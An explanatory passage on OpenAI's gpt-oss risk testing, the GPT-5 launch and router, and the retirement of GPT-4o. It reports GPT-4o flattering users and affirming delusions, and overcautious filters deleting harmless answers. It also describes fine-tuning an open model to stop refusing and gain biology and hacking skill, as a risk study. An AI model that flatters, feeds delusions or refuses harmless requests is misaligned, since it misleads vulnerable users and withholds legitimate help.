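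The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3. It was generally the strongest of the open models, often by a small margin, but much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

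The version retrained for hacking hardly improved and stayed below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. The retrained version mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and more practice at hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added only slightly to the risk that existing open models already posed, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not retrain the competing models, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. But they also used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools. The weights will still be available later, so an attacker with better tools might get more capability from them.

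The study also suggests that one possible safeguard made little difference. OpenAI had cut the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data by about half but had not done this for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

Comparing new models with existing ones creates a bigger problem. If each company releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can eventually reach a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem and wrote that developers should consider the absolute risk too. They also warned that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

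### Later open models

OpenAI's later open releases have been specialised tools. In October 2025 the company released two versions of gpt-oss that classify text according to a safety policy the developer supplies, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. In 2026 it added Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal information in text so that users can remove it, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026).

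OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. The list of OpenAI's releases from July to early November 2026 includes several GPT-6 models but no open-weight language model.

Other companies have moved well ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, with 323. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

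Raschka also calculated that a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's score 177 days earlier. Such estimates depend on the tests used, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Moonshot and Amazon are trying to approach the best closed models, while OpenAI aimed lower with gpt-oss, which at its release was comparable to the company's own small models.

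OpenAI's licence is still more generous than some rivals'. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. The gpt-oss licence has no such condition, so Altman kept his promise on that point.

One release has done little to advance Lehane's hope of spreading American AI through open models. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

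### Whether the remark changed anything

There is little sign that Altman's remark caused the change. He wrote that OpenAI was already discussing releasing weights, and the company had said in October that it wanted to. Goldman's sources pointed to customer demand and a shrinking lead over competitors, and Rao did not think DeepSeek was the main reason. Altman's public criticism of the old policy may have made it harder for him to drop the plan when the delays began, but nothing he or OpenAI has published shows this.

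The remark was more useful as a forecast. OpenAI announced an open model two months later and released it four months after that. The qualifications were also accurate. In the 22 months after the session, OpenAI released one general-purpose open model, in two sizes, while its closed models advanced from o3-mini to GPT-6. This is about what one would expect from a company whose chief executive wanted more openness but whose staff disagreed about it and which had other priorities.

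## August 2025: the GPT-5 session, the model router and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman returned to r/ChatGPT the next day with several researchers and engineers, and many of the users waiting for them were angry. Some found GPT-5 worse than earlier models at simple tasks, and others wanted the earlier models back, especially GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024.

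OpenAI had withdrawn eight models from ChatGPT without a transition period. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), users lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and their old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Only developers kept access, through the API that connects their software to OpenAI's models.

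### How the router worked

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu. Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Willison thought many people had stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and so had never tried the reasoning models.

OpenAI's solution was a router, which Altman called the autoswitcher. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, took the harder ones. The router picked one of them using four signals:

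- the type of conversation
- the complexity of the request
- whether the answer needed tools
- what the user asked for, such as "think hard about this"

OpenAI continued to train the router on data about when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Once users reached their limits, smaller versions of the two models handled their requests. Paying users could bypass the router by selecting the reasoning model themselves.

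A router's decision boundary separates the prompts it sends to one model from those it sends to the other. Suppose a router scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needs, and sends everything above 0.7 to the slower model. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would give more prompts a reasoned answer, but users would wait longer and OpenAI would need more computing power. The system card lists the signals the router uses but not the rule that combines them, so users could not tell how OpenAI had balanced quality against speed and computing power.

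### The fault on launch day

Altman told the thread that on launch day the autoswitcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He did not say exactly how long the fault lasted or how many prompts it affected. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reported that some prompts had not reached the reasoning model when they should have.

Suppose that 20 percent of prompts, an invented figure, need reasoning, and that the router sends all of them to the reasoning model. If the router breaks and the fast model answers everything, one in five prompts goes to the wrong model.

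| Invented example | Accuracy with the router working | Accuracy with the router broken |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that need reasoning (20%) | 90% | 50% |
| Other prompts (80%) | 95% | 95% |
| All prompts | 94% | 86% |

The overall figures are weighted averages: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 95 = 94, and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 95 = 86. Someone who asked only easy questions would notice no change, but someone who asked only hard ones would go from one wrong answer in ten to one in two, and would reasonably conclude that GPT-5 was a bad model.

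Even a working router sends some prompts to the wrong model. If it misrouted a quarter of the hard prompts, accuracy on those would be 80 percent and overall accuracy 92 percent. Altman promised to repair the fault and adjust the decision boundary so that users would "get the right model more often".

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of the bad answers came from the router fault, because users could not see which model had answered. VentureBeat reported that users had posted examples of GPT-5 failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. Axios also suggested that the fast model was a much smaller advance than the reasoning model, and OpenAI's own results partly support this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the fast model, gpt-5-main, got 46 percent right without web access, against 44 percent for GPT-4o. But on prompts typical of ChatGPT, its rate of factual errors was 26 percent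 lower than GPT-4o's.

### Why a repaired router was not enough

The router could choose only between GPT-5 models. OpenAI listed gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, so a user who missed GPT-4o would get a different model even if the router worked perfectly.

Some of the difference was also deliberate. In April 2025 OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic (prone to flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) and had withdrawn it within days. When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. Users who liked GPT-4o's enthusiasm might well have noticed a loss of warmth as well as flattery.

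In the thread, one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman replied, "what an…evocative image", and said OpenAI was working on something. When another user asked him to keep GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 alongside GPT-5, he said only that the company was "looking into this now", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*.

Altman gave a firmer answer just before noon Pacific time: "we are going to bring it back for plus users". He made the same commitment in a post on X that day, which Willison (2025) reproduced. In both places he said OpenAI would watch how much people used GPT-4o before deciding how long to keep it. The commitment did not cover free users, and he set no minimum period.

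On 12 August Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users. He added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

### The other promises

Altman also answered complaints about usage limits, prices and safety filters. One user wanted a plan between the $20 and $200 subscriptions. Another said ChatGPT had flagged and deleted a response about the painter Gauguin, then flagged the user's question about why. Altman said filtering was "a legit hard thing" but that people should not get banned for learning.

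The outcomes below come from Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* and from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement (OpenAI, 2026), and *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Promise in August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Double GPT-5 limits for Plus users | Within days, Altman said paying users should expect 3,000 uses of reasoning a week |
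| Make it clearer which model is answering | In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked" |
| Make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand | OpenAI added a control for the level of thinking in September 2025 |
| "Do something" about the gap between the $20 and $200 plans | OpenAI now offers a $100 Pro plan |
| Keep improving the safety filters | In January 2026, OpenAI was still promising to reduce "unnecessary refusals" |

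Altman also had to explain badly drawn performance charts in the launch broadcast. He wrote that staff had been tired and working late, and that "human error got in the way". He said the charts in the accompanying blog post and system card were correct.

### Whether GPT-4o helped or harmed people

The argument over GPT-4o quickly became one about whether people should be attached to a model at all. Platformer quoted a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, includes a Japanese comment that described the old model as "like a friend of my heart".

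Some users also wanted GPT-4o back for their work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment and 13 percent practical dependence, and some expressed both. One user wrote that GPT-4o had been a partner in a creative business and that losing it without notice was a "huge blow". Another, who had named the companion Rui, said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

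Lai also looked at how people wrote about losing the choice of model. Demands about users' rights appeared in 28 percent of the posts that mentioned this loss and 15 percent of those that did not. The figure was 52 percent among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief showed no clear pattern of this kind. This suggests that the sudden withdrawal caused a grievance separate from people's opinions of GPT-5, although Lai cautions that the data show an association and not a cause.

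The protest lasted well beyond August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them using GPT-4o mini. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two categories.

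*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, treats the protest as an "attachment-driven grief reaction" rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Lai's and Wu's results suggest this is too simple, since many people gave practical reasons or objected to how OpenAI had made the change. But both studies sampled people who had joined a campaign, with posts from 381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's, so neither study can show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

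At a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman said "a very small percentage" of people had such relationships with models, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He admitted that OpenAI had "screwed some things up", but told a reporter who asked that he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o himself.

The case against GPT-4o was that a model that agrees with everyone will also agree with people who are losing touch with reality. Shortly before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI acknowledged in a post quoted by Willison that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Platformer described two newspaper investigations of ChatGPT conversations that weekend. The Wall Street Journal examined 96,000 chats that people had posted online and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The New York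 Times studied 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation thought the man was having a manic episode.

The Journal's analysis shows that such conversations happen but not how often, because people choose which chats to post. Users' testimonials about feeling better cannot show whether the model was supporting them or encouraging a harmful belief, because someone may sincerely feel understood by a model that flatters them. OpenAI's sycophancy scores do not show this either, because they measure the model's answers and not their effect on users.

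Both sides could be right about different users, or about the same user at different times. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarised, pointed out that more careful answers to personal questions might be an improvement, but that suddenly removing the model could still hurt someone who already relied on it for such advice. This is a reason to make the change gradually, whether or not the attachment was healthy.

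OpenAI then struggled to find the right level of caution. Altman later conceded that its mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, quotes his statement.

### What happened to the router

In September 2025 OpenAI began using the router for safety as well as to match models to the difficulty of requests. If a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this on 27 September after users noticed it, although OpenAI had announced the plan at the start of the month. In Wu's account, the switching became a new grievance for the campaign. It affected the emotional conversations for which many people had wanted GPT-4o.

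The router raised the share of users who used reasoning from under 1 percent to 7 percent on the free plan and from 7 to 24 percent on Plus, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But reasoning is slower and costs OpenAI more. On 11 December 2025 the company stopped switching automatically to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented this as a way to save money.

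By the time of GPT-6, users had regained most of the choice. Paying users set how long ChatGPT thinks with a slider, and free users can select "Think" for harder questions. ChatGPT may still change models automatically, for example when a user reaches a limit, and business customers have a setting that lets it add reasoning by itself.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one, as it had forecast in October 2024. This has largely happened for paying users. GPT-6 Sol handles every setting from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro setting uses a different model. A single model can still spend more or less time on a question. OpenAI wanted the router to decide how much time GPT-5 spent, but it mostly lets users choose with GPT-6.

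### What happened to GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and because newer models had better personalities, with warmth and enthusiasm that users could adjust.

The usage figure is less decisive than it looks, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT gave everyone else a newer model by default. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a petition in which campaigners made this objection. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. Still, Altman had said from the start that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed, and he kept to that.

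He kept his promise of "plenty of notice" less well. OpenAI gave users fifteen days, which was better than none, but Platformer had argued in August that people needed at least several months to move to another model. When OpenAI announced the end of two other models in May 2026, it gave users more notice, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

The campaign continued after the retirement, but its demands shrank. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. The main petition, to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, had 23,930 signatures by October, while another for its weights had only 472. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's demands, and contrasted this with Anthropic's promise in November 2025 to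 preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

GPT-4o has remained available in the API for almost a year after its retirement from ChatGPT, but only to developers and people using their software. According to Wu, OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT on 17 February 2026, four days after the ChatGPT retirement. It scheduled the original May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the last two dated versions will shut down on 14 January 2027 and that OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement.

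### The staff sessions

OpenAI's staff held the Codex and DevDay sessions on 17 September and 9 October 2025, according to the index on OpenAI's developer forum. The notices on the forum received only 118 and 285 views.

In December 2024 the API team had taken questions on the forum itself, in a thread that drew 193 replies and more than 7,500 views. A separate thread there collects all the questions the team addressed, so readers can compare the two to see which questions the team skipped.

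The index lists no Reddit session on model behaviour in spring 2025 or on GPT-5.1 that November, two subjects that mattered a great deal to GPT-4o's users. But it also omits Altman's own sessions in January and August, so OpenAI's staff may have held sessions on these subjects that it does not list.
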